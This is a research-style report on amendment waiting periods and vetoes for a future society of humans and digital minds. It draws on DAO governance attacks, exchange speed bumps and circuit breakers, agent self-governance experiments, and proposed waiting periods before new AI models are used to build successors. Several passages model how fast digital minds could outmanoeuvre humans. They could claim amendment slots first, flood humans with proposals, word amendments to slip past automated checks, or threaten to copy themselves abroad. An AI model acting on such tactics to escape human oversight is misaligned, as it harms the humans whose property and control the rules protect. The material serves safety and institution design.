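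Compound had a similar surprise in July 2024, although it had a timelock that delayed proposals after the vote. Pahari and colleagues describe three attempts by one group to pass a proposal that the community had strongly opposed. The first two failed, and opponents cast fewer votes each time, probably because they expected the third to fail as well. In the third vote, more than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than a million. The group cancelled it a few days later after reaching a deal with other members, so the timelock at least left time to bargain.

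Some DAOs have rules to guard against last-minute swings in a vote. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late, and on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, through a proposal that had been public for about a week. The attacker had said it used the same logic as an earlier proposal that was accepted, and reviewers missed a feature that let the attacker replace the code after the vote. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 genuine ones, and the attacker took roughly 480,000 of the organization's tokens, then worth a few dollars each. The attacker later proposed handing control back, and the members accepted.

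More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the code more carefully. A contract can prevent this substitution by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved code and running only code that matches it. But that only confirms that the code is unchanged, which is much easier than working out what it will do.

### The Term Finance case

The attack on the lending service Term Finance in August 2026 is probably the most useful example for designing amendment rules, because the theft succeeded even though the service had both a delay and a veto. According to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million to governance* (2026), proposals faced a seven-day delay, and depositors could veto them.

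Term Labs depositors had to convert their shares into a voting form before they could vote, and almost none had done so. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) reports that an attacker gained a majority with roughly half an ether, worth about $1,200. The attacker then filed a proposal that looked routine. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, the proposal became executable on schedule six days later. Its first actions set the delay on later transactions to zero, and the rest drained the accounts.

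The delay did not apply to changes to the delay itself, so a single proposal could remove it and then make a change that it should have held up. To prevent this, a society could require any change that shortens a waiting period to take effect alone, after the old period has run in full. Amendments that relied on the shorter period would then have to come later, and humans would have warning that the protection was about to weaken. But Term's depositors had six days to respond and a veto, and they did not use either, so a longer sequence of warnings might have made no difference to them.

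In the same month, another DAO escaped an attack because an outsider noticed it. In *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, Faridi (2026) reports that monitoring systems at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, flagged a proposal with fewer than 48 hours left before it could take effect. The proposal threatened a treasury of about $1.2 million. The account comes from Binance, which had an interest in presenting itself well. If the account is accurate, two days were enough for a specialist with automated monitoring to respond, even though Term's depositors had not stayed attentive through a six-day delay.

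### Repairs that had to wait

Timelocks can also delay urgent repairs. In late September 2021, Compound adopted an upgrade with an error that let some users claim far too many reward tokens. About $80 million worth was initially at risk. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that created Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any fix would have to go through the full seven-day process. While members were voting on a fix, somebody triggered a routine transfer that moved more than $60 million worth of additional tokens into the faulty contract.

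Fast digital minds that found an error in their constitution would have far more subjective time than Compound's users to exploit it before a repair took effect.

Even small procedural details can slow an urgent fix. *Contract upgrade delay decision FWSS and PDPVerifier*, a June 2026 working note on services for the storage network Filecoin, describes an emergency repair the previous month. Operators had to name an exact future moment for the upgrade when they announced it, and the announcement failed when the required signers did not sign quite in sync. The proposed remedy was to let operators state a minimum delay instead, which would start whenever signing finished.

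A common solution is to give a small group the power to pause a system but not to rewrite it. A pause only prevents further harm while the normal process continues, whereas the emergency procedures in some human constitutions let a large majority pass an amendment early. One committee at Lido can pause withdrawals once, for long enough for the DAO to vote on a response, and then loses that power until the DAO renews it. Under Scroll's *Proposal* for its Feynman upgrade, the group that can pause the layer 2 network's contracts must wait before doing so again, and a minority of the security council can end the pause at any time.

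These limits matter because a pause can do harm, for example by stopping withdrawals just when people most want to make them. In a society of digital minds, a pause might stop a disputed amendment from taking effect, or freeze transfers of land, without letting whoever ordered it write new rules. Even one day would be very long for fast digital minds, so this power would need a short time limit and a quick way to appeal.

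Validators, the people who run a blockchain's computers, sometimes intervene without waiting for a vote. In September 2026, an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that had largely shut down in June, and took control of applications holding $9.5 million. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes how validators paused Neutron and then halted Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours. They also moved most of the attacker's remaining tokens on Cosmos Hub into a wallet controlled by a group of validator companies. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

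The vote had followed Neutron's rules, and the money was saved because the humans who controlled the computers refused to accept the result. This safeguard depends on those humans being honest, since people who can undo a theft in this way can also undo a legitimate decision. If digital minds controlled the computers, humans would lose this last resort.

### How many people are watching

Most DAOs have far fewer active voters than their membership suggests. Madhwal and colleagues collected data on 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals came to about 4.3% of all tokens, so a buyer with 5% could outvote everyone who normally took part if they didn't react. Among the 52 DAOs with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of delegated votes, and the ten largest held a median of 98%.

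Many DAOs require a minimum turnout, or quorum, to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but this often fails. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could make the calculation, the largest delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. That delegate could lose only if others turned up. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more people delegated their tokens. Inattention can therefore leave an organization open to capture or prevent it from changing anything.

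One advantage of concentrated power is that somebody with a large stake has a reason to read the proposals. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks in which somebody had acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, all because a trusted person or group vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. In one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, somebody held a veto but did not use it. These cases suggest that a veto is much more effective when somebody is responsible for using it. However, ten cases are too few to estimate how well vetoes work in general, and researchers may never hear about attacks that a veto discouraged.

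That strengthens the case for the permanent human office suggested earlier. Several independent offices would be harder to bribe or mislead than a single one. Each could extend a delay on its own, but none could block an amendment permanently.

### Exit and veto on a shared planet

Lido's depositors can leave because they can take their ether back to a place where Lido's voters have no power over it. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished between leaving an organization and trying to change it from within. Blockchains make leaving unusually easy, and their users can even copy the whole system and run it under different rules. Pahari and colleagues mention the division between Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, which began as one blockchain.

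Humans cannot take a copy of their land, water or electricity supply to another planet. If only one country adopted a hostile amendment, some people might be able to emigrate during a 90-day wait, provided other countries admitted them. If the amendment applied everywhere, nobody could escape it by moving. Selling would not help much either, because few buyers would pay full price for land once digital minds had published an amendment to cancel human land titles.

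A threat by humans to leave would also be less effective against digital minds. Lido earns its income from deposits, so its voters lose money when depositors leave. Digital minds that ran their own factories and power stations might lose very little if humans stopped dealing with them. They could also leave more easily than humans, by copying themselves to a data centre in another country, and could threaten to do so when bargaining for the rules they wanted.

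Humans could keep a partial exit, for example by holding savings in a system that digital voters could not change, or by keeping enough farmland and power generation under separate human control to live on. These arrangements would need strong legal and physical protection, since an amendment could otherwise abolish them. For personal safety and basic resources, humans would probably need a veto, or a rule that no amendment passes without their approval.

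A few DAOs already use votes in which a proposal passes unless enough people object, and a waiting period with a human veto would work the same way. Pahari and colleagues note that only approved people can start such a vote. If anyone could, attackers might wear out the other members by making them examine one harmful proposal after another. Digital minds could do this to humans on a far larger scale, and would need only one bad amendment to get through. If amendments required human approval instead, a flood of proposals would mostly delay the digital minds' own business.

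## Speed limits in electronic markets

Exchanges have deliberately slowed down machines whose owners compete on speed, which is rarely the purpose of a blockchain timelock. The exchanges' delays show how fast competitors respond to a delay, and whether they stop paying for speed or rush to act before a restriction begins. Most of these delays last thousandths or millionths of a second, so they can't show whether humans would make good use of a 90-day wait.

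### The race to react first

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a security, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers a share at $50.00 and the price on another exchange jumps to $50.05. Fast traders will try to buy at the outdated price before the market maker can cancel the offer, a practice called latency arbitrage. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins.

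Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. Even if every firm had identical computers and received the news at the same instant, the exchange would still have to process one message first, so each firm has a reason to pay for a tiny advantage in speed. Market makers protect themselves by widening their spreads, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

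Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts, so they don't show the races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when two or more participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

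| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | about 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Fall in the cost of liquidity if the races ended | 17% |

Extrapolating from London, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on the assumptions. They thought this cost was too small for ordinary households to worry about, but significant for large investors. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of random variation inside the exchange's computers.

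*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined orders that reached the CME futures exchange in Chicago within a few microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other. Its leading explanation is races between traders, but the public data cannot confirm this because they omit failed attempts. A society that wanted to know whether digital minds were racing to change its rules would similarly need to keep records of proposals that arrived too late.

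### IEX's delay

The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Traders call such a delay a speed bump. For comparison, the New York Stock Exchange's median processing time in 2019 was 26 microseconds, according to *Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019).

The coil delays a market maker's messages as well as a fast trader's, so it does not change who arrives first. IEX also needs software that can act while the orders are still in the cable. *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Judge Rosenbaum, 2026) describes how IEX combines the two in its new market for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a security later at a fixed price. The software watches prices on 11 other exchanges, and when it predicts from them that a price is about to change, it can cancel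 or reprice outdated offers.

News takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. The example below uses an assumed travel time of 200 microseconds and invented times for the later steps. All times are microseconds after a price changes on another exchange.

| Event | No delay | Delay only | Delay and repricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's software updates the old offer | never | never | 250 |
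| A fast trader's order arrives | 205 | 555 | 555 |
| The market maker's cancellation arrives | 206 | 556 | 556 |
| Who gets the old price? | The fast trader | The fast trader | Nobody |

As the second column shows, a waiting period that delays everyone equally leaves the fastest party ahead unless someone can use the delay to protect the others. In a society of humans and digital minds, an automatic rule might suspend any amendment affecting human property until humans had voted on it. But recognizing a clause that would weaken human property rights is much harder than recognizing an imminent price change, as IEX's software does. A drafter who knew the test could also word an amendment to avoid triggering the rule.

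The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX's options market in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, argued in court that the plan discriminated unfairly and burdened competition. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that IEX could launch the market later that year. In October, the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new market's trades.

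The ruling is better evidence that American law permits such a delay than that the delay works. Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* notes that the judges deferred to the SEC on whether the problem existed and whether the solution would work.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange stops ranking orders by their exact time of arrival. It works as follows:

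1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval without showing them to other traders.
2. When the interval ends, it ranks the offers to buy from the highest price down and the offers to sell from the lowest price up.
3. It finds the price at which the amounts that people want to buy and sell match.
4. Everyone who trades does so at that one price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange shares the available amount among them.

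In the earlier example, several traders would see that a share offered at $50.00 was now worth $50.05. None could win by arriving first, so they would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $50.05. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested an interval of one second in the 2013 version of their proposal and a tenth of a second in the published version. With the shorter interval, being one microsecond faster than a rival would matter only if the news arrived at just the right moment before the deadline, which has a chance of about one in 100,000.

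Amendment rules could create the same kind of race. If a constitution allowed one amendment a year and gave that slot to the first qualifying proposal, digital minds could claim it a fraction of a second after midnight on 1 January, before any human could file. A better rule would collect proposals until a fixed date and then let people choose among them. Digital minds could still prepare more proposals and better arguments, but they would gain nothing by filing first.

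When a market uses batch auctions, no trade can take place between them, so information that arrives just after one auction can't affect a traded price until the next (Aldridge 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Longer intervals leave prices out of date, while very short ones bring back some of the race to trade first. Aldridge describes a model by Du and Zhu in which the best interval depends on how news arrives. If news comes on a schedule, auctions should match the schedule, but if it comes unpredictably, they should be much more frequent than the news. By the same logic, an annual date for amendments would suit routine revisions better than the repair of a dangerous fault.

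The European Union's markets regulator found that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions took their prices from reference prices set elsewhere, so these auctions are not evidence that a market can find its own prices while trading only in batches.

Taiwan provides a better test, because its main stock exchange traded in batches until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. According to Aldridge's summary, a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and price accuracy improved for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy changed little for the largest. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in smaller companies' shares. *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*, which Citadel Securities wrote for the World Federation of Exchanges, also concluded that the switch improved the market, but the firm profits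 from fast trading.

By 2014, Taiwan had already shortened the interval between its auctions from 25 seconds to five. Five seconds is still 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested, so the switch to continuous trading does not settle whether their auctions would work. The switch also took place during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic. But the result shows that ending a speed race can make a market less efficient, and that restarting one can improve outcomes on average while slower participants lose.

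### A laboratory test of speed bumps

Companies rarely reveal what they spend on speed, so it is hard to measure how a delay affects that spending. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, therefore built a small market in a laboratory. They recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto and put them in groups of three, except for two groups of four.

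The students played 32 rounds, the first four for practice. In each round, the first student whose order arrived took a trading profit of 100 coins, unless a computer playing the market maker cancelled the offer first. Before trading, each student received 10 or 20 coins and could spend any part of them on a faster connection, keeping the rest. An order took five seconds on average if the student spent nothing. Spending the full amount cut this average to between half a second and two seconds, depending on the group.

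Khapko and Zoican then added delays averaging one, three or five seconds. The delays either applied equally to the students and the computer or slowed only the students, and their length was either fixed or random.

| Delay | Share of coins spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Fixed, for everyone | 75.1% |
| Random, for everyone | 71.1% |
| Fixed, for students only | 60.3% |
| Random, for students only | 58.7% |

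The fixed delay for everyone had no effect on spending, as theory predicts, because it delayed every order by the same amount. Delays that slowed only the students reduced spending by about a fifth, and making such a delay two seconds longer reduced spending by roughly another 8%. Theory also predicted that random delays for everyone would increase spending, because a student might hope that rivals would be delayed longer, but spending did not clearly increase in the experiment.

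Even when the computer had an advantage, the students still had to beat each other. Digital minds in rival factions would have the same reason to stay fast under a delay that protected humans. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, since the prize was at least five times what a student could spend. Firms deciding whether to build a microwave network might also choose differently from students in an afternoon experiment.

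In another laboratory market, batch auctions changed behaviour more than a delay had. *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) compared them with continuous trading and found less spending on speed, less predatory trading and lower transaction costs under the auctions. Batching removed most of the reward for being faster than other traders, whereas a delay leaves that reward in place.

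Some theorists expect speed bumps to increase spending on speed. Benefits Canada's *Are speed bumps in financial markets accomplishing their goals?* reports the economist Jun Aoyagi's argument that a speed bump may narrow spreads, which makes a successful fast trade more profitable. Traders would then pay more to be faster than their rivals. Aoyagi still thought slower, long-term investors would benefit.

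### Disagreement over real exchanges

Studies of real exchanges measure trading costs more often than spending on speed. Khapko and Zoican describe a 2019 study by Hu, which found that spreads narrowed and traders faced less risk of dealing with somebody better informed after the SEC approved IEX as a national exchange.

Rain can disrupt the microwave links that some traders use to send prices between Chicago and New York. Shkilko and Sokolov found that trading became cheaper when rain took away the fastest firms' advantage. Zhu (2022), in a dissertation on IEX, cites this work and a study of a special delayed order at Nasdaq. The Nasdaq study found fewer very brief price crashes and better liquidity.

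Results were less favourable at TSX Alpha in Toronto. In 2015 it introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that would trade immediately against an existing offer. Market makers could cancel their offers without waiting. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that liquidity worsened across the market. Another study, published by the Bank of Canada, found no effect on the market as a whole, although people who often used Alpha filled more of their orders. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study could completely isolate the effect of the delay.

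The delay on Toronto's Alpha exchange could do harm because market makers saw trades on other exchanges and withdrew their offers from Alpha before a buyer's order got through. One-sided waiting periods might cause the same problem in political bargaining. Suppose digital minds agreed to give up some voting rights in return for a guaranteed supply of electricity, and only humans could cancel the deal during a 90-day wait. Humans could keep looking for better terms while the digital minds remained committed. The digital minds would then have good reason to offer less or to avoid formal agreements with humans altogether. Letting either side cancel would be fairer but would make every bargain less certain.

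### Trading halts and the rush before them

Exchanges also stop trading completely when prices move too far. The rules that do this automatically are called circuit breakers, and they usually take effect after a market index falls by a published percentage. The pause gives people time to check whether the fall is justified. Sandberg gives the example of oil prices, which jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about a war 40 years earlier, and traders who stopped to check the message would have acted too late.

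A known threshold can encourage people to act before they reach it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) models this problem in a market where investors trade to share risk. Investors who expect a halt know that they will soon be unable to adjust their positions, so those with large, risky holdings want to sell some of them while they still can. This lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect because it grows as the threshold gets closer.

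China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end trading for the day. Both halts occurred on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. The market reached the second threshold only a few minutes after reopening from the first halt. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

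The speed of the second fall on each day fits the magnet effect, and the thresholds were so close together that investors had little time to wait. But the market had other problems, including weak economic news and a falling currency, and two bad days can't show how far prices would have dropped without the rule. American exchanges space their thresholds more widely, at 7%, 13% and 20%. They halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and the market didn't fall to the second threshold on any of them. An industry working group examined those halts, found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had helped calm the market.

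Long trading pauses can harm investors even when they prevent a panic. Taiwan shortened its cooling-off periods in August 2026 after investors complained that they could not rebalance their portfolios during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*. Analysts warned that prices might now swing further.

Similar rushes could happen before a freeze on amendments. Suppose a constitution suspended all amendments for a year once 10% of human-owned land had passed to digital minds. If the total reached 9%, everyone who wanted an amendment would hurry to pass it before the freeze. Fast digital minds could write one and gather the votes within an hour, before most humans had heard the news.

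One remedy would be to apply the freeze to every amendment still waiting to take effect, so that nobody would gain from a last-minute vote. Governments sometimes prevent a similar rush by applying a tax change from the day they announce it. Keeping the threshold secret would also make it harder to act early, but then citizens could not check that officials had applied the rule honestly.

A trigger also has to measure the right thing. Sandberg describes circuit breakers as automated governance for a small domain, and warns that they stop only events that somebody described in advance. They may therefore give people a false sense of security. In the land example, digital minds could take long leases instead of buying land. The total would stay below 10% while humans lost the use of their land.

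### Slowing orders without slowing thought

An exchange can impose a delay without knowing how fast any trader's computer runs, because it only has to control when orders take effect. Likewise, an office that receives amendments could enforce a 90-day wait with a calendar. A speed cap, by contrast, would require somebody to measure and restrict the minds themselves.

While IEX's cable delays an order, the firm that sent it can keep analysing the market. But any new order or cancellation has to go through the same cable, so further thought can't help the firm overtake its first order. Thinking during a waiting period for political amendments would be much more useful, because digital minds could act on their conclusions without going through the amendment office.

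An exchange also has unusual control over its own rules, because one operator runs the computers that match orders, keeps the official clock and decides which trades count. Even so, a trader who dislikes the delay at IEX can send orders to another of the 29 exchanges in the United States. An amendment office would have comparable control only if humans and digital minds accepted its clock and treated changes made elsewhere as invalid.

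## Present AI: agents that amend their rules, and waiting periods for new models

Language models can already write rules, argue about them and vote on them, so researchers can watch small groups of artificial agents change their own constitutions. AI companies have also started to propose waiting periods for new models. A company that waits 90 days before using a new model in its research slows the growth of AI capabilities, but the wait would not slow down a human or digital legislature.

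### Six agents and a blank constitution

In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera put groups of agents into Minecraft and let them vote on changes to a tax law. The agents ran on models that are now more than two years old, so the project is mainly of historical interest.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, ran a more controlled experiment with six agents in two teams of three, all using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Depending on the run, the agents gathered resources on a grid, traded goods, or played a game about contributing to a shared fund. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the weakest agent.

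Some groups governed themselves. They began with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. A simple majority could pass an amendment, which then applied to the turns that followed. Other groups had no constitution, or had a fixed one that a search program had written beforehand by generating and testing many candidate texts. Niranjani and colleagues scored each run as follows:

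score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm

The highest possible score was about 0.60, because the overseer always removed some agents. In the shared-fund game, groups with the fixed constitution averaged 0.472 and self-governing groups 0.376. The gap was wider on the grid, where the fixed constitution also ended all fighting. In trading, neither kind of constitution did significantly better than having none.

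In the shared-fund game, each agent receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents. With six agents, an agent that contributes a token gets back a quarter of a token, although the group gains half a token overall. Each agent therefore does best if it keeps its own tokens while the others contribute. Agents can also spend one token to make another agent lose three.

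The fixed constitution told agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay to punish anyone who gave less. In 30 self-governing runs across the three settings, no agent proposed a rule like this. The agents preferred minimum contributions, small percentage penalties and appeals to fairness, and mostly relied on each other to comply. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to approve sanctions against their own members. But all the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may not share this reluctance. If other digital minds do share it, humans who want penalties for breaking a rule that protects them should include those penalties in the first version of the rules.

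Niranjani and colleagues also ran the game with the same fixed constitution but lower multipliers. At a multiplier of 0.75, the fund shrinks by a quarter before the agents share it, so every contribution makes the group poorer.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Fixed constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

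With a multiplier of 0.75, the fixed constitution did worse than no constitution, because it still made the agents contribute. The self-governing agents could see the multiplier and wrote rules to suit it. This is a small example of the harm a locked-in rule can do. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from being able to amend the rules, because the constitutions also had different authors. And since the multiplier stayed the same throughout each game, no group had to repeal a rule in response to changed conditions.

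### Seats on the amending body

Some developers train a model's values using a plain-text document they call a constitution. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that countries that build their own models revise this document regularly with help from their citizens. Commitments based on human rights would stay relatively fixed, while rules for everyday operation would be easier to change. If people still disagreed about a provision after an informed debate, the document would include the minority's wording alongside the main text.

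Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned members held three-quarters of the seats on the body that decided changes. Control of those seats might therefore matter more than population size in a mixed society, where digital minds could multiply a hundredfold without gaining a seat. But the protection depends on keeping the three-quarters majority, which would be harder once the seats were worth capturing.

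The same body would draft both the main text and the minority provisions, because Beltoft and colleagues expect a separate body to write the minority provisions less well. That problem could be severe if digital minds drafted the main text and humans had to write their own objections. But if digital minds drafted both, humans would have to trust their opponents to state their case fairly.

### How to test a delay

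Niranjani and colleagues varied the multiplier but not the time between a vote and its effect. A similar experiment could test this delay. Four fast agents would act in every round, while two slow agents, standing in for humans, would act only in every tenth. The fast agents would have a majority and could gain by passing rules that took tokens from the slow ones. Approved amendments would take effect after 0, 10, 30 or 60 rounds. The slow agents would be able to veto amendments in half the runs and only read them in the other half.

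If a slow agent needs one turn to notice an amendment and another to veto it, it would need up to 20 rounds. A delay of 10 rounds should therefore fail, a delay of 30 should work, and a delay of 60 would add no further protection. If the experimenters also changed the multiplier halfway through, they could measure how much the group lost while it waited to repair an outdated rule. Ten runs of each combination would take 80 runs, fewer than half of the 180 that Niranjani and colleagues carried out.

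Agents that act rarely can still read quickly, so the experimenters would also have to limit how much text the slow agents could read per turn. Using human volunteers instead would be more realistic but more expensive. It would also show whether people stop paying attention when most amendments are harmless, as the Term Finance case suggests they may.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. AI can't do this yet, but it already speeds up AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

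*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law to slow this process. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The restriction would cover only research that makes future models more capable, so companies could test a new model during the wait. Digital minds could also still use existing models to draft and pass amendments.

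Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment for each model that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei's reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

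The argument for the wait resembles the one for the response-time condition on amendments. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that capabilities must grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. A fixed wait gives people time to find faults in a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He rejects stopping development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. In his view, a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, would delay AI's benefits, and is unnecessary because companies can build AI safely.

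How long the wait should be depends on how long a model's faults take to find. LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models have problems that short tests may miss, such as in how they behave in large groups or on long projects. The proposed wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, counted from when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named model to deal with a specific incident, but a public body would have to confirm or cancel the exception.

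In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but would require companies to make each model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Outsiders could then look for faults as well. Publication also matters for amendments, because citizens could not use a 90-day wait to respond to an amendment that only officials could read.

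### Why a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the proposed rule to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn. But each wait adds much less than its full length to the delay, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

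A waiting period of a given length slows progress more when models improve faster. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 25% faster than the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model complete work that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 12 days. Ten such waits would set them back 120 days. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, each wait would set them back 30 days.

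Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates for each of two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might still use each slightly better version immediately.

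Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will lead to an AI that Anthropic can't stop, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation. The six waits then add up to 84 days.

| Estimate | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
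| Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |
| Häggström's method: six generations | 84 days | 360 days (60 days) |

The last figure in the table comes from applying Häggström's method to a 60-day wait. It is almost three times Gould and Bostock's estimate, although the milestones differ. Much of the effect therefore depends on what people can still do during the wait, as with a delayed amendment.

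Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. The forecasts also depend on how well AI learns to do research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model based on the AI Futures Project's. Both models assume computing power grows about 180% a year, regardless of progress in AI.

In ronbodkin's version of the model, AI is slower to learn to judge whether a test result will be useful in the real world. With no pacing rules, the model predicts that an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work will arrive in February 2029. The date would be June 2027 if AI learned this judgment as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes. This one disputed assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

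### Whether a few months would be enough

Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks the waiting period is promising but too short, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so Lifland wants the two countries to agree on a slowdown. In the meantime, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

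Lifland doubts that slowing one part of AI development will achieve much, because other research continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that slightly understates the effect.

A company can also shift its effort to whatever a rule does not restrict. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research with a rule that only older models may assist that research. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the rule on older models to have longer-term benefits.

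Amodei and the critics also disagree about whether a company should wait when its rivals do not. Häggström objects that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait but won't adopt one of 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever others do. Amodei hopes instead to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This works better for a leading company, according to Amodei, though such a company also speeds up the whole field.

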